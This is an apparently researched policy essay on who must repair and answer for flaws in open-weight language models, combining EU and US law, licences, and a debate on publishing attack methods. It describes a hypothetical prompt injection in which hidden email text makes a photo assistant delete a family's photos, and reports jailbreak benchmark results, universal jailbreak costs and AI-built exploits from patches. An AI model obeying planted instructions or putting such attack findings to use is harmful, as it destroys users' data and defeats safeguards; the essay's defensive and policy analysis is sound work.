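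A serving company could do more, since all its customers' requests pass through its machines. If it spent $200,000 a year maintaining a filter for 1,000 customers, each would pay $200 a year for a filter that none of them could build alone. It could also block a new attack for everyone after seeing it once. But a single way past the filter would work against all 1,000 customers, and a setting that suits a homework helper may block requests that a clinic needs to make.

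Cooley notes that some integrators run a model themselves because they don't want to send their data to another company. They can still download signed files, filters and tests, but no supplier will be watching for attacks on their behalf. Whoever runs the model, the integrator has to set the permissions, because only the integrator knows, for example, that its agent has no reason to email a stranger.

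## Who is responsible in law and under licences

An integrator can choose to limit what its agent may do, but licences, safety laws and liability rules determine whether anyone has to protect the customer. A hypothetical case helps to compare them.

Lakeside, a company in Chicago, sells a program that sorts a family's emails, photos and documents on their laptop. Most of its European customers are in Germany. The program contains an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which Lakeside fine-tuned before building it in. The model comes from Jinhe, a company in China that publishes the weights free of charge under the Apache 2.0 licence and sells access to a hosted version. The model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents. An attacker sends a family an email with hidden text that tells the program to delete every photo, and the program does so.

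### What the licences promise

A licence sets the terms on which people may use the weights. Four common licences differ in what they restrict, but none requires the developer to fix anything.

| Licence | Warranty and liability | Limits on use | Duties when sharing an altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | "As is", with no liability | None | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
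| Apache 2.0 (many Qwen models, gpt-oss) | "As is", with no liability unless the law requires it | None | Include the licence and mark changed files |
| Llama 4 licence | "As is"; the user must also cover Meta against other people's claims | An acceptable-use policy; the largest companies need separate permission | Include the licence and start the model's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma terms (Gemma 3) | "As is", with no liability unless the law requires it | A prohibited-use policy, which later users must also accept | Include the terms and mark changed files |

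The Llama licence is the strictest for integrators. They agree to bear the cost if someone harmed by their Llama-based product sues Meta. Meta's acceptable-use policy also forbids users to hide known dangers of their AI systems from end users. An integrator that learned of a flaw and kept quiet could therefore lose its licence, though only Meta could enforce this.

Some developers have tried to make users update. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Google put a similar clause in its first Gemma terms, in February 2024, and later dropped it. Such a clause is hard to enforce because the developer doesn't know who has the files. It could also push a company into installing a version it hasn't tested.

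Apache 2.0 doesn't require Jinhe to repair the model or Lakeside to install a repair. Lakeside could pay another company for support, since the licence lets anyone who redistributes the model sell a warranty on their own behalf. Lakeside should also check that the licence covers Europe. Tencent, another Chinese developer, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licence for several Hunyuan models.

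The family never agreed to Jinhe's licence, so its disclaimer doesn't bind them. The disclaimer is also becoming less effective in companies' dealings with regulators. Van Gulik, in *Update on EU Software Regulation*, warned on behalf of the Apache Software Foundation that new European rules override most such disclaimers.

### Whether a weight file is software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most others begin on 11 December 2027. The Act covers programs that customers run on their own machines, such as Lakeside's. It generally excludes services that people use only through a browser, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026. It also excludes medical devices, which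 have their own rules.

The heaviest duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells a product under its own name. The law firm CMS concludes that any business that builds an AI model into its own product, as Lakeside does, is that product's manufacturer, whether the model is a free download or a paid service.

Jinhe's position is much less certain, because the Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". The draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), from the European Commission, interprets this as machine code or source code. A weight file holds numbers that a program uses, so it is neither in the usual sense. BCLP, another law firm, prefers a broad reading that includes any code that lets someone instruct a computer, but even that doesn't clearly include weights.

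Jinhe would have lighter duties if its software counted as open source, but the Act reserves that status for software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets everyone use, change and redistribute it. People disagree about what counts as a model's source code. If it includes the training code, most open-weight models don't qualify. Llama and Gemma 3 probably don't qualify either way, because their terms restrict use.

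| How a court might classify Jinhe's free weights | Jinhe's probable role |
|---|---|
| Not software | None, as far as the weight file is concerned |
| Open-source software that Jinhe does not monetise | Steward, if Jinhe supports it over time |
| Software supplied commercially that is monetised or not open source | Manufacturer |

A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software which others use commercially. It must have a policy for handling vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities if it helps to develop the software. It doesn't have to guarantee a repair, and the authorities can't fine it. OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first draft of the Act put liability on foundations and volunteers, and that open-source organisations spent 18 months getting it changed.

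Jinhe's hosted version makes it harder to tell whether Jinhe is the steward or the manufacturer of its free weights. The European Commission's draft treats the free and paid versions of a program as separate products, so a company can be the steward of one and the manufacturer of the other. But a company that gives software away to sell other services through it is supplying that software commercially. Jinhe would argue that its free weights are a separate product, and a regulator might reply that Jinhe releases them to promote its paid service.

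The Act places few duties on the parties between Jinhe and Lakeside. Hosting software does not by itself count as supplying it to the market. An individual who publishes a free fine-tuned version has no duties either. If Lakeside had started from such a version, the person best placed to carry a fix over to it would have been free to ignore the flaw.

### What Lakeside has to report and repair

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product, so Lakeside is responsible for what its program does, even if a court decides that the weight file isn't software. The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the weakness in somebody's system without the owner's permission. The deletion of the photos meets that test, but removing a model's refusals on your own computer doesn't, because you own the system.

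Suppose Lakeside learns of the attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It must then:

1. send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday
2. describe the product, the attack and any available protection by 9 a.m. on Thursday
3. submit a final report within 14 days of having a corrective or mitigating measure
4. tell the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, including what they can do to protect themselves

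The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. Lakeside has no office in Europe. If it also has no representative, importer or distributor there, it reports in the country where most of its European users live, which is Germany. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty covers programs Lakeside sold before the duty took effect and continues after support ends. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the duty is now in force.

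Under the final guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Lakeside would not have had to report the flaw if attackers had exploited the same model only in another company's product. Authorities will therefore hear about a flawed model one product at a time, and only after attackers have exploited the flaw in each product.

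Stewards will probably start reporting later than manufacturers. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists the two together, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The page is more consistent with the Act, because the article on stewards doesn't apply until December 2027.

From that date, Lakeside must also take care when it chooses components. The Act suggests four checks, which work poorly for weights:

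| Suggested check | What Lakeside would find |
|---|---|
| Does the component carry the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules? | Probably not, if it is free |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Most models on Hugging Face change little after release |
| Is it free of vulnerabilities listed in public databases? | The databases contain few flaws in weights |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | This depends on the tests, and a backdoor may pass them all |

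Manufacturers may not put a product on sale with a known exploitable vulnerability. A vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Without that definition, the rule could ban every product based on a language model, since all of them have known weaknesses. If Lakeside's program asked the family before deleting anything, the hidden text would have much less effect. Whether a product is legal to sell could therefore depend on its permission limits.

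Lakeside must also handle vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. Where technically feasible, it must deliver these separately from new features. This is difficult when a fix requires retraining the model, because retraining may also change other behaviour. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to CMS.

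When Lakeside finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has made. Unsloth did this voluntarily when it corrected Microsoft's Phi-4 files. Under the final guidance, Lakeside is exempt if Jinhe already knows about the flaw or no longer maintains the model, or if Lakeside no longer relies on Jinhe for new versions and fixes. The duty applies to components, which the Act defines as hardware or software, so Lakeside might not have to tell Jinhe anything if weights are neither.

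Reporting the flaw to a Chinese developer could also alert the Chinese government before Lakeside's customers have a fix. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which may cover models, require providers to inform the industry ministry within two days of learning about one. The final guidance tells manufacturers to follow the maintainer's own disclosure process, which doesn't remove this problem.

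The guidance is not binding. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* adds that the Commission has approved the text but will formally adopt it only when every language version is ready. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day nevertheless expects national authorities to rely on it.

### The AI Act and its exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, which are finished products, and general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It covers any company that supplies models in Europe, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). A model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ calculations, according to EUbusiness's report on the Commission's guidelines.

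A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. If Jinhe used 15 trillion tokens, then

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

Jinhe therefore has a general-purpose model. Its provider would normally have four duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give integrators information about the model's abilities and limits
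- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if the developer publishes its weights and information about its design and use. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a draft of the EU's voluntary code, contains the same exemption. The remaining duties mostly concern copyright. The exemption removes the one duty that would have helped Lakeside. It rests on the assumption that open publication gives integrators enough information, but weights alone don't tell them how the model responds to hidden instructions.

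Not every model with public weights is exempt. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users, as Llama's does. Inno³, a French consultancy, points out that the AI Act also assumes the developer doesn't make money from the model. Jinhe's paid hosting might therefore raise doubts about its exemption too.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* notes that the Commission can add models trained with less computing because of their abilities or wide use. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrections to the Commission's AI Office. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring an original developer to respond to flaws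 after release. Jinhe used about a fourteenth of the threshold amount of computing, so the rule probably doesn't affect it.

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original, which for Jinhe's model is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. If Lakeside fine-tuned it on 20 million tokens, it used

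6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁷

That is 250,000 times too little to make someone a model provider. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the test is whether a change affects a product's security or purpose, and CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign that it does. The same fine-tuning could therefore make someone a manufacturer under that Act, even if it doesn't make them a model provider.

Lakeside could still become the provider of Jinhe's model without modifying it. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, as Tencent does in its Hunyuan licence, a company that brings the model to Europe inside its own system counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. That company would also be using the model without permission.

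An assistant for family photos is not a "high-risk" system, so the AI Act hardly affects how Lakeside handles the flaw. If Lakeside sold a version that ranked job applicants, it would have to make the system resistant to poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and other attacks. Those duties have not started. In June, the European Parliament (2026) approved amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they postpone the high-risk rules for many systems until 2027 or 2028.

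The amendments also divide supervision. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office is solely responsible for supervising systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Because Lakeside and Jinhe are separate companies, the AI Office would generally supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the product, so neither would automatically see the whole problem.

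### Who compensates the family

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a laptop or a remote server. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it therefore covers services that people use through a browser.

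The directive's starting date may cause disputes over software. In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission treats every copy of a software version as reaching the market when the maker first offers that version. If courts applied this to the directive, a family that downloaded a November version the following January would come under the old rules. The guidance does not apply to other laws, so courts may decide differently.

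The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. The family could claim the cost of recovering their photos, unless they had a free backup. A business that lost its files would have to rely on its contract or national law.

The family would have to show that the program was defective and caused the loss. A court can order Lakeside to disclose evidence and presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Lakeside can't avoid liability by showing that the program met expectations when it was sold if it later failed to supply a necessary security update that was within its control.

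The integrator has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would fail for hidden instructions, which are a well-known problem. It might succeed for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, in which case the victim could receive nothing from the integrator.

The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

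| How Jinhe supplied the model | Whom the family can sue |
|---|---|
| Free, open source and outside a commercial activity | Lakeside |
| In the course of a commercial activity | Lakeside or Jinhe, each for the full amount |

In the second situation, Jinhe could argue that the defect was in Lakeside's design, because Lakeside let the model delete photos without confirmation. Lakeside could try to recover some of the money from Jinhe, but it accepted the Apache disclaimer when it used the model. The disclaimer can affect how the two companies share the cost, but it can't reduce what the family receives.

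The directive makes importers and authorised representatives based in the EU liable for foreign manufacturers' products, so European victims can sue them instead of suing abroad. A program that people download directly from an American website may have no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

### What American law requires

No general US law requires anyone to patch a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that left known flaws unpatched in free software they used. In 2017 attackers stole the data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had failed to install a patch for Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. The volunteers who maintained Struts had published the patch and paid nothing, but Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million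 to settle claims by the FTC and other authorities.

In January 2022 the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to fix a flaw in another free component, Log4j. These cases suggest that American regulators would look first to Lakeside. But both flaws had a patch, and a flaw in a model's weights may go months without one. In that case the FTC would have to show that Lakeside should reasonably have done something else, such as limiting the assistant's permissions.

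Injured customers can also sue under state law, for negligence or for selling a defective product. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the design of its app. In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lakeside therefore cannot simply blame the model, but a claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

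State legislation on frontier AI, the most powerful models, mostly regulates developers, but none of it requires Jinhe to repair its model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, over 100 times as many as Jinhe's model used. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents and the largest developers to publish safety plans as well. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar duties, is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

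In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of broader rules called the Great American AI Act. According to the American Action Forum, it would require developers of frontier models to write safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, and it would support maintainers of critical open-source software. That support might matter more to patching than the audits, because maintainers of free components often lack time and money. The Institute for Law & AI stressed that the text was a discussion draft, which its sponsors had not yet introduced in Congress.

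"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) identifies three main proposals. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

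The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest difference to a case like Lakeside's, because it could give injured people a claim against the original developer. That claim would depend on whether the Act covers a model as small as Jinhe's, and whether a court considers deleting photos on an attacker's orders to be the model's unintended action. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The power to block a release would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

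An earlier proposal, the RISE Act, would instead limit AI developers' liability in exchange for greater transparency, according to VentureBeat. Integrators would get more information about a model's weaknesses, but might then have to pay for more of the harm those weaknesses caused.

### Who should carry the duty

Proposals to make the original developer responsible are based on its ability to fix the problem once for everyone. Suppose 2,000 companies use Jinhe's model, a good repair costs $50,000, and the flaw will cost each company $5,000 on average. No single company would pay for the repair, but a developer liable for their combined loss of $10 million would make it immediately.

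The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, wrote a model bill for American states along these lines. A frontier developer that released weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from derivatives, even if the victim couldn't prove a defect. Integrators would be exempt. In the bill's text, the institute argues that developers use contracts to pass liability to companies with "limited ability to test or safeguard the underlying models". Meta's indemnity clause fits that description, although the bill would not cover a loss as small as the family's.

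Such a rule could also reduce the number of models people can use. Jinhe earns nothing from most copies, so it might respond to $10 million of liability by no longer publishing weights, or by excluding places with strict laws, as Tencent has. The developer can't install its fix in other people's copies or stop them from removing a safeguard. Five years of liability for every derivative would be easier to defend if the developer could end it by publishing a fix and giving users reasonable time to install it.

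The argument for holding the integrator responsible is that it knows and controls how the model is used. Lakeside chose the model, let it delete photos, and can send its customers an update. It also earns money from the product and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. Volunteers who publish free components can do none of this, which is largely why open-source groups opposed the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act.

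Making only the integrator responsible wastes effort, because thousands of companies may have to test the same weights, and few have the specialists to repair them. Some companies will avoid models that nobody maintains, which would give developers a reason to offer support. That pressure is weaker on developers who publish models for prestige or research and don't mind losing commercial users.

Sharing the duty would let each party do what it can do most easily. The developer would accept reports, investigate them and publish corrected weights, while the integrator would limit permissions, install corrections and warn customers. European law already partly divides the duty this way, but it gives Lakeside detailed duties and Jinhe perhaps none. A modest duty on large commercial developers to accept reports and say how long they will support each model would fill much of that gap without burdening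 hobbyists.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier AI models as products and let courts hold several companies responsible together for harm. It would not treat the developer as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model. Lakeside fine-tuned its copy, but the model already obeyed hidden instructions before then. Running the same attack on Jinhe's original file would show whether the fine-tuning caused the flaw, and a court could divide responsibility accordingly.

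The division of liability matters less when one party is hard to sue. If a court put 70% of a €2,000 loss on Jinhe and 30% on Lakeside, the family could still claim the full €2,000 from Lakeside under joint liability. Lakeside would then have to pursue Jinhe in China for €1,400, which would probably cost more than it recovered.

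## Whether publishing attack methods helps defenders or attackers

A court can divide the losses from an attack only after somebody has suffered them. Publishing the attack method early lets integrators test and protect their products before then, but it may also teach attackers a method they would never have discovered themselves. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much detail the finder publishes.

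### Four levels of detail

| Level | What it contains | Who can attack with it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad taxonomy | Names and definitions for kinds of attack | Almost nobody, without further work |
| Description of a technique | How an attack works and why | Someone skilled enough to build their own version |
| Collection of working prompts | The exact text of successful attacks | Anyone who can copy and paste |
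| Automated attack code | A program that produces attacks and tries them on a model | Anyone who can run the program, including on models its author never tested |

Public lists of attack types help defenders more than attackers. MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, lists ten main risks for applications built on language models, including injected instructions. NIST's report on adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. An integrator can use these lists to find kinds of attack it has never tested for, while an attacker gains less because the name of a category doesn't explain how to carry out the attack.

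Descriptions of techniques are more useful to both sides. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, explains how they work but leaves out harmful prompts, model outputs and attack code. It argues that the survey helps defenders and policymakers more than attackers, who could read the same few dozen papers anyway. That is a good argument for surveying public work, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who has just found a new attack method.

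The public benchmark JailbreakBench includes working jailbreak prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for this. The code for most jailbreaks was already public, and developers can train their models on the prompts to make the models more resistant. The benchmark's creators also showed the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them.

Automated attack code can do more damage than a fixed collection of prompts because it keeps producing new ones. Some programs send an attack to a model, read the answer and revise the attack until it works. Even if a developer trained a model to resist every prompt in a collection, a program like this could still find a new one that works.

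In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They released a taxonomy of 17 jailbreak mechanisms, their scoring rules and their overall results, but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They did this to avoid helping attackers and to keep developers from training on the test. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. Since nobody can take back a published result, the team judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from releasing it.

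### When disclosure improves security

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains how computer scientists can be right that secrecy doesn't provide security, and soldiers can be right that disclosure helps the enemy. Swire rates a disclosure's help to attackers and its help to defenders separately, each as low or high, which gives four cases. The table adds an AI example for each.

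| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the hashes of model files that contain a backdoor | Public domain: an old jailbreak that everyone knows and most filters block |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a new jailbreak that serving companies could filter if they knew about it | Military: a working jailbreak for a model that nobody can repair or protect |

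Secrecy works best when the attacker gets only one try. Hackers can usually probe a program repeatedly with little effort, so they eventually find what its maker has hidden. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. For open-weight models, L is about as high as it can be, because an attacker can test a private copy repeatedly and inspect its activations after each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute notes that privately hosted models send no data back to their provider, so the developer wouldn't know about these tests.

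Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a defence. The integrators of an open-weight model fit this description well. But disclosure also has to lead to better defences that spread among users, and both steps are harder with weights than with ordinary code.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against simply adopting the practices of software security. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part because it feared misuse. Critics of that decision argued that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Security researchers make similar arguments about software bugs.

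Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing a software vulnerability often improves security, because the vendor can usually write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it online. They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 paper on how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy except giving up the master-key system, which each building's owner would have had to do separately. Replacing an open-weight model is easier than replacing locks, but each holder of a copy still has to do it.

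"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. But the paper mainly considers AI used against people, such as a cloned voice that fools an employee on the phone, and society can't install an update against that. Flaws in a model are easier to repair, so the conclusion applies to them less strongly.

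They also argue that publication helps moderately skilled attackers most, because experts might discover the method themselves and beginners can't use a description without code. Publishing the code helps beginners too.

The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body that decides when to publish the vulnerability. The vendor tends to patch later than would be best for society because its customers bear much of the cost of attacks. A publication deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor. Such a deadline could push Meta or Alibaba to publish corrected weights, but would put little pressure on a hobbyist who fine-tuned the old ones.

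A developer may have commercial reasons for secrecy too. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which extends Swire's model, separates disclosure's effect on security from the incentive to beat competitors. A developer might keep a jailbreak quiet because rivals would mention it to customers, even if integrators would be safer knowing about it.

### A test with three numbers

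A simple calculation shows when publication reduces the number of successful attacks. Suppose that N companies have built products on the same model. Before publication, each has a probability p0 of suffering a successful attack during the year. After publication, a share m of the companies become fully protected, and the probability for each of the others rises to p1. The expected numbers of successful attacks are

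before publication: N × p0

after publication: N × (1 − m) × p1

Publication helps if the second number is smaller, which means that

m > 1 − p0/p1

If publication raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.15, more than a third of integrators have to protect themselves:

1 − 0.10/0.15 = 1/3

If publication raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, more than three quarters have to do so:

1 − 0.10/0.40 = 3/4

With 1,000 integrators and a starting probability of 0.10, attackers would succeed 100 times without publication. The table gives the number after publication.

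| Share of integrators protected | Probability rises to 0.15 | Probability rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 320 |
| 50% | 75 | 200 |
| 75% | 38 | 100 |
| 90% | 15 | 40 |

Shevlane and Dafoe's considerations fit into this formula. If attackers would probably have found the method anyway, p0 is already close to p1. If the method takes rare skill or a lot of money to use, p1 rises less. The value of m depends on whether a defence exists and how easily it spreads.

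The formula makes several assumptions:

- Integrators protect themselves because of the publication, and would not have done so after a private warning.
- Every integrator faces the same risk, and every successful attack does the same harm.
- Protection starts at once and stops every attack.
- Attackers who can't get into protected products don't turn to the others instead.

The formula assumes that an attack does equal harm in every unprotected product. Publication is safer than the formula implies if most of those products generate birthday poems, and more dangerous if most are used by clinics that update their software slowly.

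Complete protection is also unrealistic for a jailbreak, but the formula is easy to change. If the defence stops only a share e of attacks, the condition becomes

m × e > 1 − p0/p1

| Share of attacks the defence stops | Share of integrators needed if the probability rises to 0.15 | Share needed if it rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 75% |
| 90% | 37% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | Impossible |

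With a defence that stops only half of attacks, publication can't reduce the total in the last column even if every integrator installs it.

### Why open weights change the numbers

For a closed model, m can be close to 100% because the developer can protect every customer at once. For an open-weight model, m was 22% in the earlier illustration of a fix passing down a chain of derivatives, below even the one-third threshold. When half the products ran on serving companies that install the fix, m was 61%, which is enough for the small increase in risk but not for the large one.

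A published prompt also stays useful for longer on an open-weight model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect the exact wording of public jailbreaks to stop working on closed models because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. On a downloaded model, the same wording can keep working as long as someone runs that copy without protection.

Open weights can also strengthen the case for publication, because they make it easier for attackers to find a flaw unaided. Suppose publication would raise the probability of attack to 0.40. If attackers studying the weights have already raised it from 0.10 to 0.30, the share of integrators who must be protected for publication to do no net harm falls from 75% to 25%. Reports that attackers already use a jailbreak are therefore a reason for its finder to publish sooner.

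None of this helps when the attacker runs the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the study, sells competing models, but other developers' open-weight models have the same basic problem. The formula counts only attacks on integrators, so even when m is high, it leaves out the victims of a criminal who runs a private copy.

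### Turning an example into a defence

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, provide some of the best evidence that defenders can learn from attacks. They tested what a defender could do after seeing one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies:

1. A language model studied each example and tried to write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests.
2. The researchers combined the imitations with ordinary, harmless messages.
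3. They trained a guard model on this mixture to block jailbreaks before they reached the main model.

They tried this with GPT-4o and two open-weight models, one from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Mistral. On average, the new guard cut the success rate of the same six strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which it had not seen in training, by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before.

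The models are old now. The researchers also prepared the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising an attack until it got past the guard, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did with other defences. Peng and colleagues also assume that somebody notices a successful jailbreak afterwards. A company serving the model might find one in its logs, but a small integrator may have nobody checking its own.

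Their method needs very little information, which weakens the case for full publication. A serving company could train the guard from a single private report and protect its customers while the prompt stayed secret. Publication matters more for integrators that run their own guard and aren't on anyone's contact list. Someone could give these integrators the trained guard instead of the examples, but then attackers could test their prompts against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a system that could both write and detect fake news. When its creators used the detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

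### What shared benchmarks reveal

Maple and colleagues show how much integrators can learn without seeing any prompts. They gave each of eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three models with 31 billion weights or fewer, it rose by about 21 percentage points on average.

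Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse it, or failed to understand the rewritten request. The grading program also tended to err by counting safe answers as unsafe. Still, an integrator choosing a small model has reason to budget for extra protection.

The benchmark doesn't help an integrator find out whether its own fine-tuned copy has a particular weakness. The team published an overall result for each model but not separate results for each kind of harm or attack, because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error. An integrator without the prompts can't run the test itself to get those results.

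Public prompts would let integrators do this, but the test would soon become less informative. Developers could train on the prompts until their models scored well, even if slightly different attacks still worked. JailbreakBench's public prompts are therefore good for training but poor as a long-term test.

### What attackers can build from public techniques

Timm and colleagues, who work with Barton-Cooper's co-author Gleave at FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from papers, public code and online forums. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations, and 500 chosen by an experienced tester, on leading closed models from four companies. The harmful requests were about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it got useful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields.

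| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The tester's choices were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports the idea that descriptions of techniques help skilled attackers much more than beginners. But automation can replace some of that skill. With FAR.AI's tools, finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

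The results also show that developers can defend against public techniques. Timm and colleagues think the two models that resisted every combination benefited from more than a year of work on several layers of protection. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so the results don't show that either model is secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

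An open-weight model may come with few of those layers. The techniques that failed against Claude Fable 5 could still work against a product whose maker downloaded the weights and added no filters. Publishing attack methods may therefore do considerable harm to small integrators even if it does little to the best-defended company.

### From a published fix to a working attack

A finder can also reveal an attack by publishing the fix. An attacker compares the old and new versions of a program, finds the lines that changed and works out what flaw the change fixed. This used to take an expert days or weeks.

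*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI speeds up turning security patches into exploits, which are code that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser, the first in just under an hour. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for Windows, which slowed the model but didn't prevent it from building exploits.

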